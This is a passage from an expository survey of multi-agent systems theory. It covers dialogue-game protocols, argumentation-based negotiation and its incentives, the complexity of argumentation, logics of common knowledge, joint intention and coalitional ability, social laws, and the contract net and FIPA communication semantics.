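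A *dialogue game* has rules for how a conversation starts, which moves are allowed at each point, what each move commits the speaker to, and when the conversation ends. The commitments go into a public *commitment store*, an idea from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. The store holds the claims a speaker may have to defend, whether or not the speaker believes them.

McBurney and Parsons' Fatio protocol, for example, has five moves: assert, question, challenge, justify and retract. If A asserts that the road is flooded, the protocol records that A must give a reason if asked. B can question the claim, which only asks for the reason, or challenge it, which also obliges B to justify its own doubts if asked. In both cases A must then justify the claim, for instance by citing its report, and B can question or challenge that justification too.

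Fatio has no moves for opening or closing a conversation, because its designers meant it to supplement a more general message language. By contrast, Fariba Sadri, Francesca Toni and Paolo Torroni proved that negotiations under their protocol finish in a finite number of steps if the agents use the decision procedures described in their work, which McBurney and Parsons note are cooperative. The choice of rules can also affect who wins. Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge found that different classes of protocol can lead to profoundly different outcomes.

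In 2002 McBurney, Parsons and Michael Wooldridge proposed thirteen criteria for designing protocols, which McBurney and Parsons explain briefly in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*. A protocol should have a stated purpose, admit any qualified agent, make its rules known in advance and treat participants equally or declare any inequality. Its rules should help agents reach a resolution and should never leave them without a legal move or repeating themselves endlessly. Agents should be able to change their minds and retract what they said. The rules should be simple and require little computation.

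Another criterion is that an observer should be able to tell from the messages alone whether an agent is following the rules. Several protocols fail this test. One lets an agent assert a claim only if its own knowledge base, alone or combined with the other agents' commitment stores, contains an acceptable argument (in Dung's sense) for the claim. An observer can't inspect the knowledge base, and a clever agent can fake sincerity. When McBurney, Parsons and Wooldridge applied all thirteen criteria to existing protocols, none fully met all of them.

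The criteria can also conflict, since an agent that may retract anything can keep a conversation going for ever. And they don't guarantee a good deal. A and B could freely agree that A takes only B's eastern parcel, and never notice that the full swap is better. McBurney and Parsons argue that if a protocol meets the criteria, any deal between willing agents will be Pareto-efficient, but this example shows that doesn't follow.

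### Reasons that open up a deal

In bargaining by offers, agents exchange only possible deals and know from the start how much they want each one. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) lists ways this can go wrong. An agent may lack the information to compare two deals, or the time to process it. It may never have thought about a new product, or it may pay extra for a brand of car because it wrongly believes the brand is safer. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents can therefore give reasons along with their offers.

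An early example is PERSUADER, which Katia Sycara built in the 1980s to mediate simulated disputes between companies and unions. It looked for compromises in records of earlier disputes. If one side refused a proposal, the program could change it or produce an argument meant to change how much that side valued its goals. Rahwan and colleagues use a union dispute to show how even a simple explanation saves effort. A union rejects a pension plan, so management tries other pension plans. If the union had explained that it wanted shorter hours, management could have worked on those instead.

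Giving a reason can also make a new deal possible. In an example by Simon Parsons, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings (1998), one agent wants to hang a picture and has a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver. Another wants to hang a mirror and has a nail. Both believe they need a hammer and a nail. Suppose success is worth 10 to each. The picture agent offers the screw and screwdriver for the nail, but the mirror agent has no use for them and refuses. Since there is only one nail, the best they can do for both sides is to toss a coin for the hammer and nail, which is worth 5 to each on average. Then the picture agent explains that a screw will hold a mirror. The mirror agent accepts the trade, and each gets 10.

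This example makes argument look more necessary than it is. The picture agent could have offered to hang the mirror itself in return for the nail, and the mirror agent wouldn't have needed to know how. So the advantage of arguing depends partly on what the protocol allows agents to offer. The mirror agent also has to decide whether to believe the explanation, since the picture agent would get the nail even if the screw didn't hold. The mirror agent can test a screw, but many claims are harder to check. If the two agents' interests were completely opposed, the mirror agent would have good reason to ignore any claim it couldn't check.

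Rahwan and colleagues also count threats and promises of reward as arguments, because they can change another agent's position. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik included both among the six kinds of argument their agents could use, which ranged from an appeal to common practice, the mildest, to a threat, the strongest. The other four were pointing out that the other agent had acted differently before, reminding it of a past promise, appealing to its own interests and promising a reward.

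Unlike the advice about the screw, threats and rewards change the consequences of a choice. Suppose A wants B to take a parcel that would add 2 km to B's route and cut 6 km from A's. A could promise to carry a parcel for B tomorrow, which would cut 3 km from B's route and add 1 km to A's. Overall, B would travel 1 km less and A 5 km less. Alternatively, A could threaten to block the depot gate, which would add 3 km to B's route. B would then do better to take the parcel, but it would travel 2 km more than if it had never dealt with A, so the agreement isn't individually rational compared with B's original position. Both the threat and the promise work only if B believes that A would follow through.

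The claim that argument helps agents with conflicting interests is therefore too broad. In their 2002 review, McBurney and Parsons call it reasonable to suppose that giving reasons makes a successful outcome more likely, but this is a hypothesis. They later cite simulations by Nishan Karunatillake that compared negotiation with and without argument to find out when argument helped. Rahwan and colleagues also acknowledge that argument-based models are typically more complex than the alternatives.

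### When it pays to keep quiet

An agent that can argue can also choose what to leave out. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, show how this can pay. In a version of their example set at the depot, three agents have five arguments between them:

1. The depot thermometer has been broken since Monday. (A)
2. It didn't freeze last night, according to the depot thermometer. (B)
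3. The hill road is icy, because it was wet and the forecast was for frost. (C)
4. A's van can reach the hill village by noon. (A)
5. A's van can bring back the village's returns by evening. (A)

Argument 1 attacks 2, which attacks 3, which attacks both 4 and 5. If the agents present every argument, the grounded extension is {1, 3}, and one of A's arguments is accepted. If A withholds argument 1, about the thermometer, the grounded extension is {2, 4, 5}, and two of A's arguments are accepted. The group then sends a van up a road that may well be icy, although A knew that the evidence against ice was worthless. Hiding an argument leaves A with no extra work, unlike hiding a parcel.

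Rahwan and Larson asked when rules for arguing are incentive-compatible. In their model, all agents reveal their arguments at once, a judge accepts the grounded extension, and each agent wants as many of its own arguments as possible in it. Agents may hide arguments but can't make them up, because a verifier would catch them. One argument *indirectly* attacks another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. For example, if A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks D, then A indirectly attacks D. Rahwan and Larson prove that if no agent has arguments that attack each other, directly or indirectly, then each agent does best to reveal everything, whatever the others reveal. This is because a new argument can push another out of the grounded extension only by attacking it directly or indirectly, so revealing one more argument can't push out any of the agent's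 own.

They also present the condition as necessary, but their proof shows only that, in one framework that violates it, an agent benefits from hiding an argument. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009) give a counterexample in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. In a version adapted to the hill road, A has an extra argument that attacks argument 3 directly, for instance that a crew gritted the road at six. All A's arguments now succeed whatever B and C reveal, so A has no reason to hide the broken thermometer, even though argument 1 still indirectly attacks argument 4.

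The 2009 paper also drops the assumption that agents care how many of their arguments succeed, which it concedes is rarely realistic. Instead, each agent cares about a single argument. An agent then does best by being honest if none of its other arguments attacks that one, directly or indirectly. If agents can also invent arguments, the paper adds a second condition, that no argument an agent lacks may help to defend the one it cares about. This amounts to requiring that the agent has no useful lies to tell. The dispute about the flood does not meet this second condition, because A could have made up the claim that B's report was about another road, and B would need to see the report to check.

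### How hard the questions are

Even honest agents have to work out which arguments succeed. A framework with 100 arguments has about 10³⁰ possible sets of arguments, far too many to check one by one. A program can avoid more of this search for some questions than for others.

| Question about an argument | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
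| Is it in at least one stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows manageably with the size of the framework. For the NP-complete questions, a program can quickly check a "yes", because an admissible set or a stable extension that contains the argument proves it, but no known method finds such a set quickly in all large cases. For the coNP-complete question, a program can quickly check a "no". Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that the last question is harder still. To show that an argument is missing from some preferred extension, a program has to produce an admissible set without the argument and then show that no larger admissible set includes that one. The second step is itself a hard problem.

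These are worst cases, and programs often do much better. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has tested them since 2015. *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) announced the final results of the sixth competition in February 2026. According to *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, the organisers chose 322 frameworks, each with at least 100 arguments, and gave each program 20 minutes of computing time per problem. A program's score was its average time, with 40 minutes counted for every problem it failed to finish.

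According to ICCMA's *Results and Data*, a program called mu-toksia came first on both questions about preferred extensions. It averaged 88 seconds to decide whether an argument was in at least one of them and 127 seconds to decide whether it was in all of them. Given the scoring rule, it failed on at most about 4 per cent of the first kind of problem and 5 per cent of the second. Of the ten tasks in the main competition, mu-toksia won four, and two other programs, Fudge and Scallop, won four and two.

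Most of the frameworks came from artificial generators, though, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the programs would handle real disputes. A separate track changed the framework between questions, which is closer to what happens in conversation. It had only two entrants, Scallop and mu-toksia. Scallop was faster on three of the four tasks, and the organisers flagged a conflicting answer on the fourth.

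### Where the arguments come from

All these results take the arguments and attacks as given. Critics object that this skips the hardest part, and that a list of attacks between pairs of arguments can miss a conflict. Suppose a van has room for only two of three large parcels, and there is an argument for loading each one. Any two of the arguments are compatible, so none attacks another. The set of all three arguments is therefore conflict-free and admissible, even though the van can't carry all three parcels.

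*Structured argumentation* answers this objection by building arguments from smaller parts. In one version, *assumption-based argumentation*, the designer supplies rules, assumptions that agents may make without proof, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument is a chain of rules that leads from assumptions to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if it proves the contrary of an assumption the other relies on. In the van example, the assumptions are that each parcel goes in, and a rule states that if any two go in, the third stays out. Any two assumptions now produce an attack on the third, so the impossible load is no longer conflict-free.

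The flood example works the same way. B's argument assumes that its report is about the road outside the depot. Suppose there is a rule that a report with another town's postcode is about another road, and B's report has such a postcode. A program can then derive argument e and its attack on b by itself, and Dung's definitions still apply. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* extends the approach to conversations, using functions that determine which utterances an agent may make next. If agents follow these functions and the dialogue also passes a limited check, its outcome is acceptable in Dung's sense.

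Computers can handle this richer kind of framework too. ICCMA's 2025 competition included 320 assumption-based problems, and the program ASPforABA won all six tasks, with average scores between 162 and 344 seconds. Apostolakis and colleagues report that one set of problems, modelled on a real application, was computationally simple, while another was hard by design.

Someone still has to write the rules and contraries, or get a language model to extract them from text, and the agents have to use the same ones. If B has no rule that connects postcodes with roads, it won't recognise A's objection as an attack, and the two agents will compute different extensions from the same two reports.

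## Logics of shared knowledge, joint intention and group ability

A shared rule about postcodes would let B recognise A's objection, provided both programs mean the same thing by "postcode". Partners also have to keep track of what the others know, are committed to and can do. Researchers have built formal languages for each of these, so that a designer can state exactly what a team needs and check whether a system provides it.

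### One word with two meanings

Suppose agent A's van has a weak lift and can't take anything over 20 kg, while agent B's van is short and can't take anything longer than a metre. Each agent uses "large parcel" to mean one its own van can't take. They agree to swap their eastern and western parcels as long as none of them is large. B then hands over a 40 kg box of tiles that is half a metre long, and A hands over a 2 kg curtain rail that is 2 m long. Each has kept to the deal as it understood it, but neither van can carry the parcel it received. Better bargaining wouldn't have helped, because each agent correctly calculated the value of the deal it thought it was making.

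An *ontology* is an explicit shared vocabulary that defines the terms used in messages. Here it could replace "large" with "heavy" (over 20 kg) and "long" (over 1 m). It can also include general statements, such as "heavy parcels need a strong lift", which let a program work out that A's van can't take the tiles. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published OWL, a language for writing ontologies that programs can reason with in this way. If two companies use different ontologies, someone still has to discover that one company's "large" is the other's "heavy". Even with a shared ontology, agents can disagree about facts, such as whether a particular road is closed.

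### Knowing what the others know

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define an agent's knowledge in terms of its history, which consists of the information it started with and the messages it has sent and received since. The agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the world that fits this history. If B has had no news from the west since yesterday, its history is the same whether or not the road flooded overnight, so B doesn't know that the road is clear, even if it is.

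A group can know something in several senses:

- The group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if its members could work it out by pooling what they know. Suppose A knows that a certain postcode belongs to another town, and B knows that its report has that postcode. Together they have distributed knowledge that the report is about another road, although neither knows it.
- *Everyone knows* a fact p, written Ep, if each member knows it.
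- The group has *common knowledge* of p, written Cp, if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end: Cp = Ep ∧ EEp ∧ EEEp ∧ …

An old puzzle shows why the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes. Bob reasons in the same way, so the second time both say yes. If their father had made no announcement, or had told each child privately, they would have kept saying no, because Alice couldn't have been sure that Bob knew about any mud.

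### Two generals and a messenger

Agents usually have no one to gather them, so they have to share knowledge by sending messages. The computer scientist Jim Gray illustrated the difficulty in 1978 with a story about two generals camped on hills to the north and south of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They have no plan and can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way.

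Suppose the northern general sends the message "Attack at dawn", and it arrives. The southern general now knows the plan, but the northern general doesn't know that the message arrived, and so won't attack. The southern general sends a confirmation, which also arrives. Now the northern general knows that the southern general knows the plan. But the southern general can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, and knows that the northern general won't attack without it. If the northern general confirms the confirmation, the northern general can't be sure that this message arrived either. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know that it arrived.

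No cleverer exchange can solve the problem. Halpern and Moses give a proof by induction:

1. Suppose some procedure guarantees a joint attack once k + 1 messages have arrived.
2. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages are enough.
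5. Repeating the argument removes every message. But without any messages the southern general has never heard of the plan and won't attack.

So any procedure that guarantees that neither general attacks alone also guarantees that neither ever attacks.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives two reasons why generals cannot guarantee a joint attack when their channel is unreliable. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and the generals can never have common knowledge that a message has arrived. Even a reliable channel may not be enough. Halpern and Moses show that if a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and neither side can tell which, every further level of "I know that you know" takes another second, so the two sides never reach common knowledge.

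Real networks routinely coordinate machines, because few tasks need certainty and perfect simultaneity. If every message arrives within a known time, agents can use a *timestamp*. Suppose messages take at most four minutes and the two vans' clocks differ by at most one. At 9:00 on its own clock, A sends a message that includes the time by which it will have arrived on both clocks, 9:05. Each agent can rely on the message once its own clock shows 9:05, and can count on the other to do the same at 9:05 on its clock. If A and B only need to start within a minute of each other, this is as good as common knowledge. For tasks without a deadline, it can be enough that everyone eventually finds out.

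If messages can get lost, the generals have to accept some risk. Suppose each messenger has a 90 per cent chance of getting through. The northern general can send three and attack without waiting for a reply, and the southern general can attack if any of them arrives. The northern general then attacks alone one time in a thousand. Asking for confirmations can make matters worse. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which the players' computers automatically confirm every message until one gets lost. A player whose last message has gone unanswered should think it slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was. Rubinstein proved by induction that, with the payoffs he assumed, this doubt keeps the players from ever taking the risk of acting, however many confirmations they have received.

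### What partners owe each other

Knowing the same facts doesn't make agents a team. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, point out that drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and follow the same rules but aren't acting together, as drivers in a convoy are. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, describe a convoy in which one driver leads another until the follower knows the way home, and each intends to play its part as long as the other does. These intentions aren't enough to hold the convoy together. If the leader realises that it doesn't know the way, it may speed off. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way. Even if both drivers are considerate, neither can be sure how the other will interpret a stop or a turn.

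Levesque and colleagues therefore define a stronger commitment, using *mutual belief*, which is like common knowledge except that beliefs can be wrong. An agent has a *weak goal* to achieve p with a partner if one of these is true:

- It doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- It believes that p will never be true, and wants this to be mutually believed.

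Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* to achieve p for a reason q if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least a weak goal to achieve p, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds. The agents have a *joint intention* to do something if they have a joint persistent goal of having done it while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it.

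Suppose A has left with the two eastern parcels and B with the two western ones. They jointly intend to deliver all four today because the customers are waiting. After 2 km, A finds the east road closed until tomorrow. A now believes the goal is impossible and stops pursuing it. Its weak goal becomes a goal of making the closure mutually believed, so A has to tell B. This helps B because one of the parcels in A's van is B's own, and B's owner may want to warn the customer. Until it hears from A, B can keep driving west without checking whether A has given up. If the two agents had only separate intentions, A could have gone home without telling B.

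The definition is hard to reconcile with the story of the generals, because Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach the right mutual belief. If A's radio is unreliable, A can't be sure that B heard, B can't be sure that A knows it heard, and a program that followed the definition literally would keep calling forever. Agents could presume that a message has arrived unless they have reason to doubt it, at the risk of being wrong. Levesque and colleagues suggest including a time limit in the reason q, so that the commitment could lapse at 6 p.m. whatever had happened.

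### Plans with gaps

A and B may set off before they have decided everything, such as what to do with a parcel when nobody is at home. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe agents that start with partial plans and complete them together. Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. They have a *SharedPlan* if:

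- they mutually believe that they will use a certain recipe (a set of steps and constraints), though they may have settled only part of it;
- each intends that the dinner gets made;
- each intends that the other succeeds in their own steps;
- each step has its own plan, made by one of them or by both.

All of these can be incomplete. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without knowing how, in which case she must at least plan to find out.

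Grosz and Kraus distinguish *intending to* do something from *intending that* something happens. Kate intends to make the appetiser, so she has to work out how. She also intends that Dan makes the lasagne, so she won't plan to use the only suitable pan when he needs it, and she will consider helping if he has trouble, but she doesn't have to cook it herself. If A found the road closed, it would drop its intention to deliver the eastern parcels, leaving a gap in the plan. It would still intend that the parcels get delivered, so it would consider anything that might help, such as telling B or paying a cyclist to take them round the barrier.

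A joint intention requires A to report the closure to B, whereas under a SharedPlan reporting it is one of the actions A will consider because it may help. Grosz and Kraus also let an agent leave a plan for other reasons, such as needing its resources elsewhere. The agent then explains itself only if it has a further motive, such as wanting the same partner to work with it again. Levesque and colleagues allow an agent to give up only when the goal is achieved or impossible, or the reason for it has gone. Grosz and Kraus consider this too rigid and add that the earlier theory hardly deals with incomplete plans.

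Their theory is more realistic about how plans develop, but the strict duty to report is more useful to agents with different owners. If A must report every failure, B can treat silence as a sign that A is still on its way. If reporting is optional, B has to guess A's other motives or keep checking. Neither theory lets B tell whether A has the intentions it claims, and Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that theirs offers no way to detect deception. Both have influenced working programs, including teams built on joint intention that researchers later tested in simulations.

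### What a group can bring about

However committed they are, A and B can't deliver a parcel if someone else can always stop them. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, introduced formulas of the form ⟨C⟩φ, which means that the members of group C can act so that φ will be true whatever everybody else does. This is *coalition logic*, and it covers one step at a time. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, describe a logic that covers whole sequences of steps. One of its formulas is

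⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ ◇ delivered

In words, A and B have strategies that ensure the parcels will eventually be delivered, whatever the other agents do. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and □ in its place would mean "always".

Alur and colleagues give the example of a train and the controller of a railway gate. The train can wait outside or ask to enter. The controller can then grant, refuse or delay the request. If the controller grants it, the train can enter or decide not to. The formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ ◇ inside is false, because the controller can refuse every request. The formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ ◇ inside is also false, because the train may never ask. But ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩ ◇ inside is true.

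A program can check such a formula by working backwards. It starts with the states in which the train is inside. It then adds every state from which the group can force the system into a collected state in one step, and repeats until there is nothing to add. For the train alone, the program adds the state in which the train has permission and then stops, because the controller decides what happens after a request. For the train and controller together, it collects every state.

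The time this takes is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of possible transitions between states. It can still be long, because the number of states can grow very quickly. A system described by 20 yes-or-no facts can have more than a million states. Designers may also want to answer the harder question of whether any system could satisfy a formula. Walther, Lutz and colleagues (2006) proved in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete* that the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

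Coalition logic also assumes that groups with no members in common can always use their powers at the same time. This fails if A and B can each take the last free loading bay, since they cannot both take it. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops this assumption, along with the assumptions that agents always have an available action and that everybody's actions together determine a single outcome.

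Incomplete information causes a more serious problem. Suppose a key is in a safe with a four-digit code that A doesn't know. Some code will open the safe, so if strategies can depend on every fact about the world, A counts as able to open it at the first attempt. To avoid this, each agent's strategy must depend only on what that agent has observed. Alur and colleagues show that checking what a single agent can achieve then takes exponential time in the worst case. For a group whose members see different things and remember what they have seen, the problem is *undecidable*, which means that no program can always give the right answer. For this they relied on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) supplies a full proof, which shows that a program able to check every such formula could also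 determine whether any given computation will run for ever, which no program can do.

*Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem becomes decidable in some cases where the agents form a hierarchy, each seeing everything that the agents below it see. A dispatcher who receives all of a driver's data would form such a hierarchy with the driver, but A and B, on different roads, would not. Checking is also possible if agents choose their actions without remembering the past, though it remains hard. Similar obstacles arise in planning under partial observation.

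### Rules that make talking unnecessary

Designers can make it easier for agents to achieve their goals by restricting what other agents may do. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes *social laws*, rules that the designers agree on in advance and build into every agent. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating or asking a central controller.

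Shoham and Tennenholtz test the idea mathematically on robots that move around an n-by-n grid. Their simplest law makes all the robots follow one winding route through every point. The robots never collide and don't need to see one another, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need nearly 10,000 moves to reach the point just behind it. A better law assumes that robots can see their immediate neighbours. It sets out one-way main roads across the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes a route inside each block. If the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, a journey that takes a lone robot t steps takes about t + 2n steps on a large grid. A journey of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid, but each robot can plan its journeys without knowing where the others are going.

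A law must be strict enough to stop agents from obstructing each other, but not so strict that they can't achieve anything. Shoham and Tennenholtz call for a law under which every agent can get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. They prove that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, but designers need to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work.

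The approach depends on agents obeying the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) observes that if agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to follow. Everyone keeping right is a Nash equilibrium, but everyone giving way at a junction may not be, because a van in a hurry can gain by pushing in if it expects the others to brake.

### Agents that know too much

A common objection is that these logics describe ideal reasoners. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that has received a 500-digit number therefore "knows" its prime factors, even if no computer could find them in a reasonable time. Halpern and Moses accept that their definition ignores computing power and that some applications need a definition that takes it into account. The theory of joint intention likewise assumes that agents have consistent beliefs, always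 know their own goals, and never change their minds after judging a goal impossible.

The objection does little to weaken the impossibility results. If two generals with unlimited reasoning power can't guarantee a joint attack, two ordinary programs can't either. The objection matters much more when a designer uses one of these logics to show that agents will succeed, because a real agent may fail to draw a conclusion that the proof assumes it will draw.

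Common knowledge looks especially unrealistic because it seems to require agents to learn infinitely many facts, a difficulty that *Common knowledge revisited* discusses. Halpern and Moses reasonably reply that the father's announcement puts the children in a single state, in which each of them knows both that at least one child is muddy and that they are all in that state. The children therefore don't have to work through each level of what they know about one another's knowledge.

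*Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* notes that work on logics of ability under incomplete information has been mainly theoretical, with very little research on their practical use. The paper presents a method for finding strategies that depend only on what agents can observe.

Agents built on language models clearly show the gap between ideal and actual reasoners. If the model's history is the text it has received, then an agent that read about the road closure a hundred pages ago still "knows" about it, even if it now drives straight to the barrier. Such an agent also may not keep a list of intentions that a designer could compare with the definition of a joint intention. But the definition implies that a designer can test the agent's behaviour by closing the road and checking whether the agent tells its partner before it turns back.

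## Interaction protocols and what a message commits its sender to

If A tells B that the east road is closed, B's program has to recognise the message as a report and not as an offer or a request. The designers of an interaction protocol define these message types in advance, along with who may send each type and when. An early example, the contract net, lets agents hand out tasks without a central controller. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes it for networks of processors that work together on one problem, such as mapping the traffic in an area from many sensors.

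### Announcement, bid, award, report

The agent that has a task is the *manager*, and the agent that carries it out is the *contractor*. An agent can be the manager of one contract and the contractor in another at the same time. Suppose B wants someone else to deliver its eastern parcel:

1. **Announcement.** B broadcasts a short description of the task (one parcel, 3 km east), the conditions a bidder must meet (a van with room for it), the information a bid must contain (the extra distance) and a deadline for bids.
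2. **Bid.** A meets the conditions and bids 0 km, because it will drive past the address anyway.
3. **Award.** B ranks the bids and awards the contract, before the deadline if a bid is good enough. The award message contains whatever A needs to start work, such as the full address.
4. **Report.** A delivers the parcel and reports the result. During a longer task it could also send interim reports.

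Managers and contractors choose each other in Smith's simulated sensor network. The managers have computing power but no sensors, and they need contractors that are spread over the area and have different kinds of sensor. The sensor nodes prefer the nearest manager because communication is more reliable over short distances. Each sensor node therefore waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline to bid to that manager, and each manager picks a good mixture of locations and sensor types from its bids. If nobody bids, a manager can ask the other nodes to reply at once if they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. The replies help it decide whether to wait or relax its conditions. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again.

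Some of Smith's rules suit only cooperative agents. Bids are binding, so an agent that wins several contracts has to carry out all of them. Smith considered letting agents refuse awards, but this would have required at least one more message per contract. A manager, however, can end a contract by sending a termination message, and contractors receive no payment.

At the depot, the contract saves B 6 km and A nothing. If one company owns both vans, it will want A to bid anyway. If the vans have different owners, A has a reason to bid only if B takes A's western parcel in return. A could announce that parcel as a second task, but by then B may already have what it wanted. A therefore needs a promise from B, the manager, before it accepts, but none of the four messages is a promise by the manager.

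### Messages as actions

The idea that a promise is something a speaker does, not just describes, comes from *speech act theory*, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed in the 1950s and John Searle extended in the 1960s. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, illustrate it with the words "the door is open". A speaker can inform someone that the door is open, request that it be open or promise that it will be. These are three different acts with the same content. B's message "I can take the west" left it unclear which act B was performing.

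Agent languages remove the ambiguity by giving the type of act its own label, the *performative*. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, describe KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, as the first attempt at a practical language of this kind. An agent uses its performative "tell" to change what the receiver believes, and "achieve" to change the receiver's goals. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body made up of companies and universities, then produced a similar language. The standard, FIPA (2002), defines 22 types of act. B's announcement might look like this:

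| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Performative | Call for proposals |
| Sender and receiver | B, A |
| Content | Deliver parcel 17 by noon, for how much extra distance? |
| Language | The notation in which B has written the content |
| Ontology | The vocabulary that defines "parcel" and "extra distance" |
| Protocol | Contract net |

An agent that doesn't recognise the ontology can reply "not understood", the only one of the 22 acts that every agent must support.

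The standard also defines what each act means. For these definitions, researchers borrowed from planning, where an action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) summarise Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault's 1979 definition of "request". The speaker must want the action done, believe that the hearer can do it, and believe that the hearer believes so too. The effect is only that the hearer knows what the speaker wants, since a speaker can't force anyone to comply.

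FIPA's definition of "inform" has the same form. When agent i informs agent j that φ is true:

- Condition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes φ is true or believes it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. So the sender must believe what it says, intend the receiver to believe it too, and not think that the receiver already has a view. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants to be believed. Whether the receiver then believes φ depends on how far it trusts the sender.

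FIPA defines several other acts in terms of "inform". To "agree" to do something is to inform the other agent that one intends to do it. This is too weak for A. If B agrees to take the western parcel and changes its mind an hour later, it has broken no rule, because its message was true when B sent it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, noted that neither the original KQML nor FIPA's language had performatives that commit an agent to a course of action.

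### Checking what a program believes

A more basic difficulty is checking whether an agent has followed the standard. Suppose A informs B that the western road is flooded, and B finds it dry. A followed the standard if it believed its own message, but B has no way to find out whether it did. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, therefore asks for definitions that an independent observer could use to determine whether an agent complies. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that definitions based solely on beliefs and intentions are unsuitable for most multi-agent applications, because different people build the agents in different ways and there is no uniform way to determine what each one believes.

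Even with A's source code, an engineer might not be able to tell whether A believes the road is flooded. Suppose A's program stores a probability of 0.6 that the road is flooded and avoids any road with a figure above 0.5. One engineer could say that A believes the road is flooded, and another that A is unsure. Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that the definition of "inform" works as a specification for the sender's program, but that nobody could verify that a program met it, because nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of beliefs and intentions to programs in general.

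FIPA acknowledges that an agent may not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but puts such cases outside the standard's scope. That is a large omission for agents that bargain, because the earlier examples of hidden letters and invented parcels all depend on insincerity.

Defenders of mental-state definitions reply that designers can give "belief" an exact meaning for a particular kind of program. Wooldridge did this himself in the 1999 paper. He replaced belief with knowledge, defined much as Halpern and Moses define it, but in terms of the program's current state instead of its history. One can then prove compliance from the code. But knowledge in this sense is always true, so an agent that passes on a false report in good faith violates the rule.

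Vieira and colleagues use AgentSpeak, a programming language in which an agent has an explicit list of beliefs and a library of plans. They define exactly how each type of message changes the agent's beliefs and goals. An engineer can find out whether A believes that the road is flooded just by looking at A's list. In *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification*, Huget and Wooldridge (2004) show how to automate such checks with software that searches the states a program can reach.

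This answers the complaint that "belief" is vague, but not the complaint that beliefs are private. Vieira and colleagues accept that their definitions formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents. All these methods also require access to the agent's program, so a company can usefully test its own agents with them before deploying them, but B's owner can't use them on A.

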